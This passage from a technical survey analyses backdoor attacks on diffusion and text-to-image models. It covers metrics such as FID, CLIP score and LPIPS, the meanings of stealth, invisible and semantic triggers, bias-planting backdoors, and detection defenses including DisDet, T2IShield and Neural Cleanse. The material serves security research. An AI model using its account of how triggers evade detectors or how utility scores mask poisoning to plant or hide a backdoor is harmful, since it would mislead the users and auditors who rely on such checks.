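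The clean model also needs to be tested with the trigger, because an unusual character can change an image by itself. Struppek and colleagues built their attack on earlier evidence that a single non-Latin character can bias the images of an ordinary model. A clean model given "dog" with a Cyrillic "о" might sometimes draw a cat, and that effect should not be attributed to the backdoor.

Some researchers also test a clean model for comparison. Chen et al. report a clean-model ASR of 0% for each of their four types of target. Zhai et al. and Struppek et al. give the target prompts to a clean model to find the CLIP score that an ideal attack would reach. Lin et al. don't include a clean model in their dog-to-cat comparison, so it is unclear how many images GPT-4o or the ImageNet classifier would have labeled as cats if the generator had no backdoor.

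Researchers also have to leave out prompts that already mention the target, because GPT-4o checks only whether the target appears. Using the same prompts and starting noise for the clean and backdoored models makes the comparison more precise, because differences between easy and hard prompts largely cancel. Each triggered image then has a counterpart from the clean model, and researchers can count the pairs in which GPT-4o's answer changes from "no" for the clean model's image to "yes" for the triggered one, and the pairs in which it changes the other way.

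These runs can replace some of the human labeling. The clean model's rate on triggered prompts can stand in for $f$, and its rate on rewritten prompts for $s$. The corrected figure then measures the attack's success relative to a clean model prompted openly for the attacker's target. The rewritten prompts have to match the attack. For the target prompt attack, the right reference is a clean model's pictures for "A photo of a cat", where the ImageNet classifier should easily recognize the cat. For EvilEdit, it is a clean model's pictures of the user's original scene with a cat in place of the dog, where the same classifier may miss many of the cats.

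## Measuring utility on clean inputs

An attacker also needs the model to work well on clean inputs so that people keep using it. A generator has no single correct output for a clean input, so researchers can't score its accuracy and instead compare a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. *CADMA* (2026) proposes a new measure of this kind and notes that the comparison is inherently difficult because both sets are finite samples from complicated distributions.

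### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Most backdoor studies measure utility with FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. The calculation has four steps:

1. Generate pictures from clean noise or clean prompts, and choose a set of real pictures, often the training set.
2. Run every picture through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keep the 2,048 feature values from a late layer instead of the label.
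3. Calculate the mean and covariance of these features in each set: $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the real pictures, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the generated ones.
4. Combine them in the formula

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the average features of the two sets. The second compares how much the features vary and how they vary together. With one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero.

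FID also depends on the number of pictures. Estimates from a small set contain random errors, and errors in either direction raise the score. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared two separate sets of real CIFAR pictures and found an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 pictures in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. These scores are almost inversely proportional to the number of pictures, so 10,000 in each set would give about 5.

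In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) state that the standard number of generated pictures is 50,000. They used 10,000 and warn that this raises the score. Chou and colleagues also generated 10,000 pictures for BadDiffusion and compared them with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. This upward bias should be similar for a clean and a backdoored model if both generate the same number of pictures, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score alone. Scores based on different numbers of pictures are not comparable.

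### When the backdoored model scores better

Planting a backdoor in an image generator often lowers the FID of its ordinary pictures, and a lower FID is better. On celebrity faces, Chou and colleagues report an FID of 8.43 for the clean model and 7.51 for a model backdoored with 50% poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the clean model scored 14.83, and ten backdoored versions with 5% poisoning scored between 8.09 and 9.92.

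These comparisons put the clean model at a disadvantage because Chou and colleagues tested it as downloaded but trained the backdoored versions for 50 more epochs on CIFAR-10 or 100 more on the faces. With the gray-box trigger, the hat target and 5% poisoning, the FID was 16.85 after 10 epochs, 12.27 after 30 and 8.65 after 50. On the faces, six backdoored models with different triggers and poisoning rates had FIDs between 7.25 and 7.51. They therefore probably outperformed the clean model because of something they shared, such as the extra training.

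A lower FID after further training doesn't necessarily mean better pictures. Chou and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 outputs with the training images, so a model that had begun to copy those images would also score well.

A fair control would be a clean model given the same amount of further training on clean data. Chou and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, but their description of it is contradictory. They report its FID as about 28.59 and call this better than the downloaded model's 14.83, although a lower FID is better. They also call the backdoored models competitive with the control, which suggests that it scored well. If 28.59 is a misprint for 8.59, the description makes sense and the control is level with many of the backdoored models, but this is only a guess.

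Comparing the backdoored models with one another avoids the problem, since all of them were trained for a further 50 epochs. The table gives the FID for three combinations of trigger and target.

| Poisoning rate | Gray box, Corner | Gray box, shoe | Stop sign, Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.92 | 8.22 | 8.83 |
| 20% | 12.86 | 8.13 | 8.35 |
| 50% | 20.10 | 8.42 | 8.14 |
| 90% | 55.42 | 12.25 | 7.98 |

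More poisoning did not worsen the FID with the stop sign, but it raised the FID more than fivefold with the gray box and the Corner target. Chou and colleagues suggest that a simple trigger can make training collapse at high poisoning rates. We can't tell from the FID of 55.42 alone whether the pictures were malformed, lacked variety or showed the target without the trigger.

Extra training can't explain the results of Pan and colleagues, who trained their clean and poisoned models with the same settings. They found these FIDs at 10% poisoning:

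| Data and model | Clean | Square trigger | Hello Kitty trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 5.868 | 5.460 | 6.005 |
| ImageNette, Stable Diffusion | 22.912 | 22.879 | 22.939 |
| Caltech15, Stable Diffusion | 46.489 | 44.260 | 45.351 |

On CIFAR-10, one poisoned model's FID was 0.41 better than the clean model's, and the other's was 0.14 worse. Whether chance could explain these gaps depends on how much FID varies between clean models. Razafindralambo and colleagues trained five clean CIFAR-10 models from different random seeds and got an average FID of 4.79, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If Pan and colleagues' models vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.14 but is unlikely to produce one of 0.41.

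But that variation may not carry over to a different model. When Razafindralambo and colleagues trained four models on larger pictures of faces, the scores averaged 24.20, with a standard deviation of 5.70. Pan and colleagues give one score per model, so their table doesn't show how much their scores vary. The ImageNette differences are negligible, and the Caltech15 scores are based on only about 3,000 pictures per model. The table is good evidence that poisoning did little harm to these pictures, but weak evidence that it improved them.

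FID also improves slightly in some cases where the attacker trained on no pictures. In Chen and colleagues' tests on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the clean model had an FID of 18.65, and eight backdoored versions scored between 18.15 and 18.43. Seven of the eight attacks only trained text encoders on text or edited the model's weights directly. Those seven models can't have improved by learning from new pictures, so an FID gain of this size shouldn't count as a benefit of the backdoor.

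### A test without the trigger

Pan and colleagues calculated FID only on images generated from prompts for non-target classes. Their poisoned model put a square on most of the images it generated for the target class, garbage truck, but those images did not affect the score.

In attacks with a trigger in the input, clean sampling leaves out the backdoored behavior automatically. Suppose the trigger covers 14 by 14 pixels of the starting noise, the size Chou and colleagues used, and shifts each of the three color values by 0.5. Write $g$ for the whole shift. The probability that a clean draw of noise lies closer to the triggered center than to the clean one is

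$$\Phi\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift changes 588 values, so its length is $0.5\sqrt{588}$, or about 12.1, and the probability is less than one in a billion. A test with 10,000 draws will almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds only to noise near the triggered center. Similarly, a test with ordinary English captions will miss a backdoor that responds only to a Cyrillic letter.

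Clean accuracy has the same limitation, since a classifier's test images don't contain the trigger either. Both measures can detect only the side effects of planting the backdoor. They respond differently when the backdoor leaks, meaning the target sometimes appears without the trigger.

### How a rare target affects FID

If a classifier starts mislabeling 1% of clean images that it used to get right, its accuracy falls by one percentage point. FID has no such simple relation to the number of bad outputs. Suppose a share $p$ of a generator's clean outputs shows a fixed target image, and the rest are the same as a clean model's. Let $m$ be the clean model's mean feature vector, $t$ the feature vector of the target, and $d$ the distance between them. The leaky model's mean is $m + p(t-m)$, so the mean term of the FID between the two models is

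$$\|p(t-m)\|^2 = p^2d^2$$

When $p = 0.01$, the mean term is $0.0001\,d^2$. If the squared distance $d^2$ is 400, the term is 0.04, which is half the standard deviation among the five clean CIFAR-10 models.

The covariance term may be much larger. The leaky model's covariance is

$$\Sigma' = (1-p)\Sigma + p(1-p)(t-m)(t-m)^{\top}$$

The added variance is roughly proportional to $p$ instead of $p^2$. Its effect depends on $\lambda$, the variance that the clean features already have in the direction of the target. If variation in that direction is uncorrelated with variation in the others, the covariance term is approximately

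$$\left(\sqrt{(1-p)\lambda + p(1-p)d^2} - \sqrt{\lambda}\right)^2$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $d^2 = 400$, this gives:

| Clean variance $\lambda$ | Mean term | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.58 |

The covariance term is small only if $pd^2$, which is 4 here, is small compared with $\lambda$, so ordinary pictures must already vary a great deal along the direction from their average to the target. A cat photograph might meet this condition as the target if the ordinary pictures are varied animal photographs, but a cartoon might not if they are portraits. If the target is a distribution, $p$ times its covariance must also be small compared with the clean covariance in every direction.

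Researchers usually compare the backdoored model with real pictures instead of with the clean model's outputs. If the clean model's mean already differs from the real mean by $b = m - \mu_r$, the leak changes the mean term by

$$2p\,b\cdot(t-m) + p^2d^2$$

The first part can be negative, so a leaked target can lower the FID by moving the average features closer to the real ones. The false activation rate avoids these complications because it counts leaked targets directly.

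### Noise that scores better than photographs

FID compares only the means and covariances of feature distributions. Chen proves that for any feature distribution with nonzero covariance, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance, so the FID between the two is zero.

Chen also built an example from 512 images of random noise, adjusting their pixels until their Inception features approximately matched the mean and covariance of those from a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still looked like noise but had an FID of 24.7. Real photographs outside the reference set scored worse, at 58.6.

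The small sample explains part of this result. A set of 512 pictures can vary in at most 511 of the 2,048 feature dimensions, so even real photographs score badly. Chen fitted the noise images directly to the reference set, which reduced this error for the noise images but not for the photographs. Ordinary diffusion training doesn't optimize FID, so a backdoored model is unlikely to produce such images by accident, but in the backdoor scenario the attacker controls the training and the user relies on the score. Anyone who looks at the pictures will recognize noise, but a user could miss subtler differences, and the score might not reflect them either.

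Another weakness is the use of Inception. The network was trained to separate ImageNet classes, so its features may not capture what matters in faces or drawings. *CADMA* uses features from DINOv2, a newer network, and cites evidence that they agree better with human perception. But better features don't remove the limitation to means and covariances, and Chen produced similar reversals with features from an earlier DINO network.

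### What other measures detect

Five other measures can supplement FID. The last column of the table gives the change in each measure, relative to the clean model, when a share $p$ of the outputs from clean inputs shows the target.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can detect | Effect of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| KID | Inception features of two sets | Many differences in quality or variety | Proportional to $p^2$ |
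| CMMD | CLIP features of two sets | Any difference in these features, given enough pictures | Proportional to $p^2$ |
| CLIP score | A picture and its prompt | A poorer overall match | Proportional to $p$ |
| Question-answering accuracy | A picture and details of its prompt | Missing objects or attributes | Proportional to $p$ |
| Same-seed LPIPS | A clean and a backdoored model's pictures from the same noise | Changes in individual pictures | Average proportional to $p$, but single pairs stand out |

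KID, the Kernel Inception Distance, comes from Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. It is a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of pictures within each set with their similarity across the two sets. For generated features $x_1,\dots,x_m$, real features $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and a similarity function $k$, called a kernel, the estimate is

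$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}$$

Unlike FID, the KID estimate is unbiased. A small sample makes it noisier but doesn't raise it on average, and it can be slightly negative. Chen points out that because KID's kernel is a polynomial of degree three, KID can't distinguish two distributions if the averages of all products of up to three features agree.

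CMMD measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of CLIP features, using a Gaussian kernel. With that kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical, so CMMD can detect any difference between them if the samples are large enough.

KID and CMMD, which are based on squared MMD, are insensitive to rare targets. Suppose a backdoored model draws the target on a fraction $p$ of clean inputs and otherwise matches the clean model. For any kernel, the squared MMD between the two models is exactly $p^2$ times the squared MMD between the clean pictures and the target. A 1% leak therefore produces only one ten-thousandth of the value for a model that always draws the target.

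FID, KID and CMMD also combine quality and variety in one number. *CADMA* measures variety separately by pairing each real picture with at most one generated picture that has similar features. The share of real pictures that have a match measures coverage, and two other scores show where the model draws too few or too many pictures of a kind. These scores could reveal a backdoored model that still draws good pictures but no longer draws some kinds.

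None of these set comparisons measures whether a picture matches its prompt. If a text-to-image model generated the right pictures for the wrong prompts, its FID wouldn't change. The CLIP score on clean prompts can detect this failure. Question answering, which Lin and colleagues use in their benchmark, can also show which object or attribute is missing.

### FID and CLIP scores on Stable Diffusion 3

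Chen and colleagues measured FID and the clean CLIP score in their attacks on Stable Diffusion 3. For each type of target, they tested altering each of the seven possible combinations of the three text encoders. The table gives the average and range of the seven results, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

| Target | FID | Clean CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 24.46 | 15.03 |
| Whole prompt | 25.5 (24.59 to 26.04) | 15.0 (14.44 to 15.47) |
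| Object | 25.0 (24.51 to 25.45) | 15.0 (14.51 to 15.35) |
| Style | 24.9 (24.47 to 25.12) | 15.2 (14.87 to 15.83) |
| Action | 24.8 (24.34 to 25.10) | 15.1 (14.56 to 15.58) |

Whole-prompt attacks raised the FID most, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of changing an entire picture. The choice of encoder mattered about as much. The average FID across all four targets was 25.3 when the attack altered T5-XXL, by far the largest encoder, and 24.7 when it didn't. The largest increase over the clean model was only 1.58 points.

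On clean inputs, the backdoored models' CLIP scores stayed near the clean model's, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacks left utility unaffected. However, they used 10,000 captions for FID and only 50 for the CLIP score. The CLIP scores vary by more than a point with no clear pattern, so these scores can rule out a large loss of utility but not a small one.

The scores for ordinary captions are also puzzlingly low. The clean model's pictures scored 30.61, about twice as high, when Chen and colleagues compared them with the whole-prompt targets. A calculation that matched pictures with the wrong captions, for instance, would give low scores that hardly change under an attack.

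### The same noise in both models

A more direct test gives the clean and backdoored models the same prompt, starting noise, and random numbers during sampling. LPIPS then measures the difference between the two pictures. If planting the backdoor changed nothing on clean inputs, the two pictures in each pair are identical. If the target leaks into 1% of clean outputs, about one pair in a hundred should differ sharply. An average over all pairs would mostly hide these pairs, so researchers should look at the full distribution of distances and inspect the pairs with the largest ones.

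The two models may draw different but equally good pictures, so a large LPIPS distance doesn't show that the backdoored model's picture is worse. The test works best when the attacker has modified an existing model and researchers have the original. Razafindralambo and colleagues note that earlier research found that diffusion models with different initial weights tend to produce similar pictures from the same noise, so the test may also work for models trained separately.

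A user who downloads a modified version of Stable Diffusion can give it and the original the same prompts and compare the pictures. But further training without a backdoor also changes the pictures, often on purpose, so a difference alone isn't evidence of a backdoor. The user would have to look for pictures from the modified version that are unrelated to their prompts, or for the same unexpected picture appearing repeatedly.

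## What stealth means when the output is visible

Researchers use "stealthy" to describe at least five properties of backdoors, and a backdoor can have some of them without the others. The table lists what looks normal in each case.

| What looks normal | How researchers measure it | Does it exist for classifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior without the trigger | Clean accuracy for classifiers; FID, CLIP score and false activations for generators | Yes |
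| The trigger | Size of the change to the input; statistical tests on inputs | Yes |
| The output | Mismatch between prompt and picture; viewers' judgments | Barely, since a label has no appearance |
| Training data and procedure | Poisoning rate; mismatched labels or captions; changes to the loss | Yes |
| Internal activity | Neuron activations; attention maps | Yes |

### A wrong label and a wrong picture

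A classifier's output is a label from a fixed list, so any wrong label a backdoor produces could also come from an ordinary error. The clean traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues mislabeled about one sign in ten. If a network labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, an observer who sees the sign can tell that the label is wrong, but not whether a trigger or an ordinary error caused it. With only the label, the observer can't detect the mistake at all.

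An unrelated picture exposes the attack to a user who asked for something else, especially if the same picture appears again. A changed object is less obvious, and a faint change of style may look like normal variation in the model's output.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program can detect such mismatches. As a simple baseline for its own detector, the paper computed the CLIP score between each prompt and its picture and treated a low score as a sign of a backdoor. The table shows how often this check flagged prompts with and without the trigger.

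| Attack | Change to the picture | Triggered prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 100% | 64% |
| Target prompt attack | Whole prompt overwritten | 96% | 36% |
| EvilEdit | Object swapped | 87.5% | 50% |
| BadT2I | Object swapped | 56% | 44% |
| Target attribute attack | Style added | 64% | 32% |
| BadT2I | Style added | 32% | 36% |

For BadT2I's style attack, the check flagged clean prompts slightly more often than triggered ones, so it was useless for detecting the attack. Failed attacks are unlikely to explain this, because Lin and colleagues found the style in 91.3% of triggered images. The CLIP score is also a poor substitute for a human viewer. It flagged only 44% of triggered prompts in BadT2I's patch attack, although a person would easily see a patch in the corner.

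Partial changes to an image are harder to recognize as an attack because clean models also make mistakes. Li and colleagues compared the objects in each prompt with those in the picture and flagged every difference as suspicious. This produced false alarms on 93% of clean prompts, partly because clean models draw things that nobody requested, such as a tree. Users accustomed to such additions have little reason to suspect an attack when they see another.

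Some attacks give the user no reason to object, because the image still matches the prompt. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Naseh, Roh and colleagues changed only features that the prompt left open. Their attack made the chosen biases four to eight times as common. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes backdoored models that respond to "burger", "coffee" and "drink" with pictures of McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola products, which still fit the prompts.

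Such a backdoor is visible only across many pictures. Suppose a feature appears in 10% of a clean model's pictures for some prompt, and the backdoor raises that to 60%. One picture with the feature is weak evidence of a backdoor, but six or more in a set of ten would be strong evidence, since a clean model would produce that many in only about one set in 7,000. The user would have to generate the set and think to count that feature.

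### Who sees the picture

A conspicuous output is a problem for the attacker only if someone who would object sees it. Lin and colleagues mention attackers who use a backdoor to get offensive images past a safety filter. These attackers type the trigger themselves and want the resulting image, so they need to hide the image only from the company that runs the model.

In other cases the viewer doesn't know about the trigger. Chen and colleagues, who attacked Stable Diffusion 3, point out that users often copy prompts from untrusted sources and that tools for improving prompts can insert rare strings. An unrelated picture might lead such a user to examine the prompt, while a slightly different style probably wouldn't. If a program collects generated pictures as training data and nobody looks at them, even an unrelated one may go unnoticed.

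A conspicuous output can even be the purpose of a backdoor. Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, suggest that a model's owner could plant a backdoor to prove ownership later. The owner would submit triggered inputs to a suspected copy and check whether it produces a picture that no other model would. In their test, the mean squared error (MSE) between the output and that picture was 0.026 for the model with the backdoor and 0.452 for one without it.

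### Triggers that a program can notice

People rarely look at starting noise, so a trigger there mainly has to evade automated detection. Defenders have an advantage here over defenders of classifiers, because clean noise follows a known distribution, while nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary photographs.

Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, built a check on this fact. They consider triggers that blend an image $\delta$ with clean noise $\epsilon$:

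$$\tilde x_T = (1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\epsilon$$

Blending moves the mean of the noise from zero to $(1-\gamma)\delta$ and reduces its standard deviation from 1 to $\gamma$. To detect such changes, they sort an input's values into 50 bins and compare the resulting histogram with that of clean noise. If $p_i$ is the share of the input's values in bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the share for clean noise, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

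$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Two samples of clean noise also differ a little, so Sui and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of clean noise plus three standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, clean noise scored 0.031 on average with a standard deviation of 0.012, so the threshold was 0.067. Triggered noise averaged 0.183 for TrojDiff and 0.269 for BadDiffusion, and the check detected all of it. The backdoored models' FIDs, between 4.52 and 4.74, were too close to the clean model's 4.60 to reveal the backdoors.

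These high scores may come from the narrower spread as well as the shifted mean. With $\gamma = 0.6$, a value that Sui and colleagues use, the narrower spread alone gives a divergence of $\tfrac12(\gamma^2 - 1 - \ln\gamma^2)$, or 0.19. Image size also affects detection. On celebrity faces with four times as many values per picture, the clean average fell to 0.007 and the threshold to 0.016, so a smaller shift was enough to exceed the threshold.

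Sui and colleagues also show that a trigger can pass this particular check, so a normal histogram doesn't prove that the noise is clean. But no reliable noise trigger can be undetectable by every test. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean noise and $\tilde P$ that of triggered noise. For any model,

$$\text{ASR} - \text{FAR} \le \text{TV}(\tilde P, P)$$

where FAR is the false activation rate and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The best possible test has a detection rate that exceeds its false alarm rate by exactly this distance. If a backdoor responds to 99% of triggered noise and almost no clean noise, some test can therefore separate the two almost perfectly. Running the backdoored model and looking for the target is one such test, but a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target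 may not find it.

### The price of an invisible trigger

Li, Ma and Cheng define invisibility by limiting how much any input value can change, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le C$. Lin and colleagues call this attack InviBackdoor, and in their benchmark it did worst among the attacks on unconditional models. The table gives the results at 10% poisoning.

| Attack | MSE from the target | FID |
|---|---|---|
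| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.21 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.50 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.71 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 58.19 |

In this benchmark, a less visible trigger came with less reliable targets and worse clean pictures, but invisibility may not have been the cause. In the original experiments on the same dataset, Li and colleagues reported an MSE of 0.003 at only 5% poisoning, and an FID of 11.76 against the clean model's 12.80. Tightening the limit $C$ from 0.4 to 0.1 raised the MSE, but it stayed below 0.003.

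The difference may come from training. The original run took about three days on one graphics processor, while the benchmark run took nine hours on a server with eight. If the benchmark used only one of the eight, its model probably received much less training.

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence against a general trade-off. The largest change its trigger makes to a CIFAR-10 image is 0.04, compared with 0.47 for earlier triggers. At 5% poisoning, the attack succeeded every time, while VillanDiffusion succeeded 56% of the time.

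Han and colleagues call their trigger undetectable because people can't see it and because it evades Elijah and TERD, two defenses that try to reconstruct the trigger. Elijah missed the backdoor at all seven poisoning rates they tested, and TERD recognized none of the triggered noise. Evading defenses, unlike being hard to see, depends on the defenses as well as the trigger, so a better defense could detect the same trigger. The researchers also report that their trigger still shifts the noise distribution about as much as earlier ones do, and they consider such a shift necessary for a high success rate.

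Hiding the trigger does not make the output less conspicuous. Li, Ma and Cheng attacked a model that fills in missing parts of photographs. Their trigger changes each pixel value by at most 0.04, too little for a person to notice, but the user gets back a picture of a hat whatever the instructions were.

### A trigger made of meaning

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SemBD, an attack whose trigger is the meaning of a prompt. In one example, the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, in any wording. Prompts that trigger the backdoor contain no odd character or fixed phrase for a reader or a program to find. The attack succeeded on all 100 test prompts, which were paraphrases that the researchers had not used to plant the backdoor.

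The disadvantage for the attacker is that innocent users may describe the same scene, or one close to it. Chen and colleagues measured how often incomplete versions of the trigger set off the backdoor:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

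The trigger is inconspicuous, but the model does not behave entirely normally without the complete trigger. A utility test on general captions would barely show this, because few of them describe anything close to the trigger.

Damage can also occur near the target. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied the target attribute attack, with a trigger that adds the style of a black-and-white photo. Without the trigger, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a color picture. They measured how far the attack had moved each prompt's encoding with a drift score,

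$$\text{SDS}(y) = 1 - \cos\big(E_{\text{clean}}(y),\, E_{\text{bd}}(y)\big)$$

where $E_{\text{clean}}$ and $E_{\text{bd}}$ are the clean and backdoored text encoders. On average, 120 prompts that asked for the target style or a similar one drifted 9.4 times as far as 120 matched prompts that didn't. The ratio was 3.2 for a blurred style and 1.5 when the target was a dog.

Chen and Zhu argue that standard tests miss this damage because few test prompts include the target. If one caption in 500 describes a black-and-white photo and the model gets every one of them wrong, its overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. A classifier can have the same problem, but its user can measure accuracy for each class. A user of an image generator has no complete list of styles and objects to test.

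### Traces in the training and inside the model

Training data and procedures that look normal make a backdoor stealthier only if someone can inspect them. The poisoning rate determines how easily an auditor will find wrong labels or mismatched captions. If 5% of the examples are visibly wrong, an auditor who looks at 60 random examples has a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Han and colleagues argue that their attack would work even if users could inspect the poisoned dataset, because the trigger is imperceptible. But each poisoned example also needs the target image, so poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 would produce 2,500 examples with the same target, which would look odd even if the trigger were invisible. The training code also has to compute a different loss for these examples. EvilEdit leaves neither kind of evidence because it edits the model directly and uses no training data. The edit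 took 17 seconds in Lin and colleagues' benchmark.

Earlier researchers found neurons in classifiers that respond strongly to triggered inputs and fairly weakly to clean ones. Lin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in diffusion models by comparing activations on triggered and clean inputs at each denoising step. With BadDiffusion, some neurons were much more active early in the process, and the difference then faded. With the DreamBooth attack on Stable Diffusion, the differences were more even across neurons and grew as denoising went on. An inspector therefore has to choose which denoising steps to examine as well as which neurons.

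The image content an attacker targets can also affect how normal the model's internal activity looks. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested SemBD against two versions of T2IShield, a defense based on detecting unusual attention patterns. The two versions detected 100% and 98% of triggered prompts when the target was a single object, but 25.8% and 2.0% when it was a scene with several objects. They also flagged 11.4% and 5.4% of prompts given to a clean model, so for these scenes only the first version's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate.

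### Is preserving the prompt success or stealth?

An attack that replaces a requested dog with a cat may or may not keep the bench the user also asked for. Lin and colleagues count keeping the rest of the prompt's content as part of the attack's success, and measure it with the preservation success rate (PSR). In *BlackMirror*, Li and colleagues instead call attacks that keep this content stealthier.

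Preserving the rest of the picture could count as success, since it may be part of what the attacker wants. An advertiser who wants a certain drink in users' beach scenes gains little from a picture of the drink without the beach. This doesn't apply to attacks meant to overwrite the whole prompt.

Keeping the bench arguably counts as stealth because many attackers don't care about the bench itself. They want people to see the cat, and they keep the bench so that the user doesn't become suspicious. If so, keeping it helps only when someone compares the picture with the prompt, and makes no difference to people who never saw the prompt.

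PSR is a poor measure of stealth because it leaves out the part of the prompt that the attacker changed. A user who asked for a dog on a bench will probably notice the missing dog first. EvilEdit's object swap and BadT2I's style attack have similarly high PSRs, but the simple CLIP check flagged far more of EvilEdit's triggered prompts.

It therefore makes sense to count preserving the rest of the image as success when the attacker wants only a partial change, and to measure visibility separately. Researchers could show people each prompt with a picture from either the clean model or the triggered one, and ask whether anything looks wrong. The difference in the rate of "yes" answers would measure how noticeable the attack is. A perfect swap of a dog for a cat would probably score high on success and low on stealth, while a black-and-white version of the requested scene could score high on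 both.

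## Why defenses built for classifiers transfer poorly

Lin and colleagues argue that defenses built for classifiers do not carry over directly to image generators, and papers on defending diffusion models often repeat the claim. The argument is that each defense relies on a feature of classifiers that image generators lack, such as a finite list of labels, training images sorted into classes, or an output that takes only one pass through the network. The defense therefore either cannot run on a generator, or runs but no longer separates backdoored models or inputs from clean ones.

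A defense that needs a label cannot run without one, but a defense that gets a weak signal from a generator may only need a better measurement. The feature a defense needs is also sometimes available, since some diffusion models take class names as input and a defender can attach an image classifier to a generator's output. The argument that classifier defenses transfer poorly therefore has to be checked for each defense.

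### Searching for a trigger for every label

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in a trained classifier by trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that activates a suspected backdoor. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, illustrate a simplified version with a classifier $f$ that separates cats from dogs. For the label "cat", the defender takes $n$ pictures of dogs and looks for one pattern $\tau$ that makes the classifier label them all as cats:

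$$\tau_{\text{cat}} = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\text{cat},\, f(x_i + \tau)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, which is small when the classifier is confident in the label "cat". The defender then repeats this for "dog". Turning every dog into a cat should take a large change, so if $\tau_{\text{cat}}$ is far smaller than $\tau_{\text{dog}}$, the classifier probably has a backdoor that targets "cat".

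With more labels, the defender computes an anomaly index. If $s_c$ is the size of the pattern for label $c$, the index is

$$A_c = \frac{|s_c - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An unusually small pattern with an index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor. Suppose nine of ten labels need patterns of size 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120, while the tenth needs only 20. The tenth label has an index of 4.2, and none of the others is above 1.3. With only two labels, both sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67. Neural Cleanse therefore needs several labels, most of them without a trigger.

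An and colleagues argue that trigger inversion methods built for classifiers don't work on diffusion models, which don't output labels. These methods search for a trigger by minimizing a classification loss and compare pattern sizes across labels, so both steps need labels. Some other defenses stamp an inverted trigger on clean images of one class and check whether the share of labels that flip passes a threshold such as 90%. This test also needs labels, and a defender who doesn't know the target image can't compare the outputs with it instead.

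A defender cannot try every possible target picture, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ pictures. They could test labels instead by attaching a classifier to the generator's output and, for each label, searching for a shift in the noise that makes every picture fit that label. In principle this could find the TrojDiff backdoor that produces horses, but a classifier of animals and vehicles has no label for a target such as Mickey Mouse. The search would also be slow, because testing one candidate shift can take 1,000 denoising steps instead of one pass through a classifier.

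An unusually small trigger is harder to interpret in a text-to-image model than in a classifier. No small pattern should make a classifier label every picture "cat", so finding one is suspicious. But the word "cat" is supposed to make a text-to-image model put a cat in almost any picture, so a search for the shortest text that produces cats would probably find that word before it found a trigger.

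An and colleagues also object that Neural Cleanse needs clean samples from a victim class, which diffusion models don't have. This objection is weaker because the clean input to an unconditional model is ordinary noise, which anyone can draw. Unlike a classifier, a diffusion model can also generate its own clean data, and An and colleagues themselves repair backdoored models using pictures that those models generated.

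Trigger inversion doesn't require labels, however. An and colleagues still search for a trigger, but they replace the classification loss with a condition on how the trigger shifts the network's noise estimate.

### Perturbing the input

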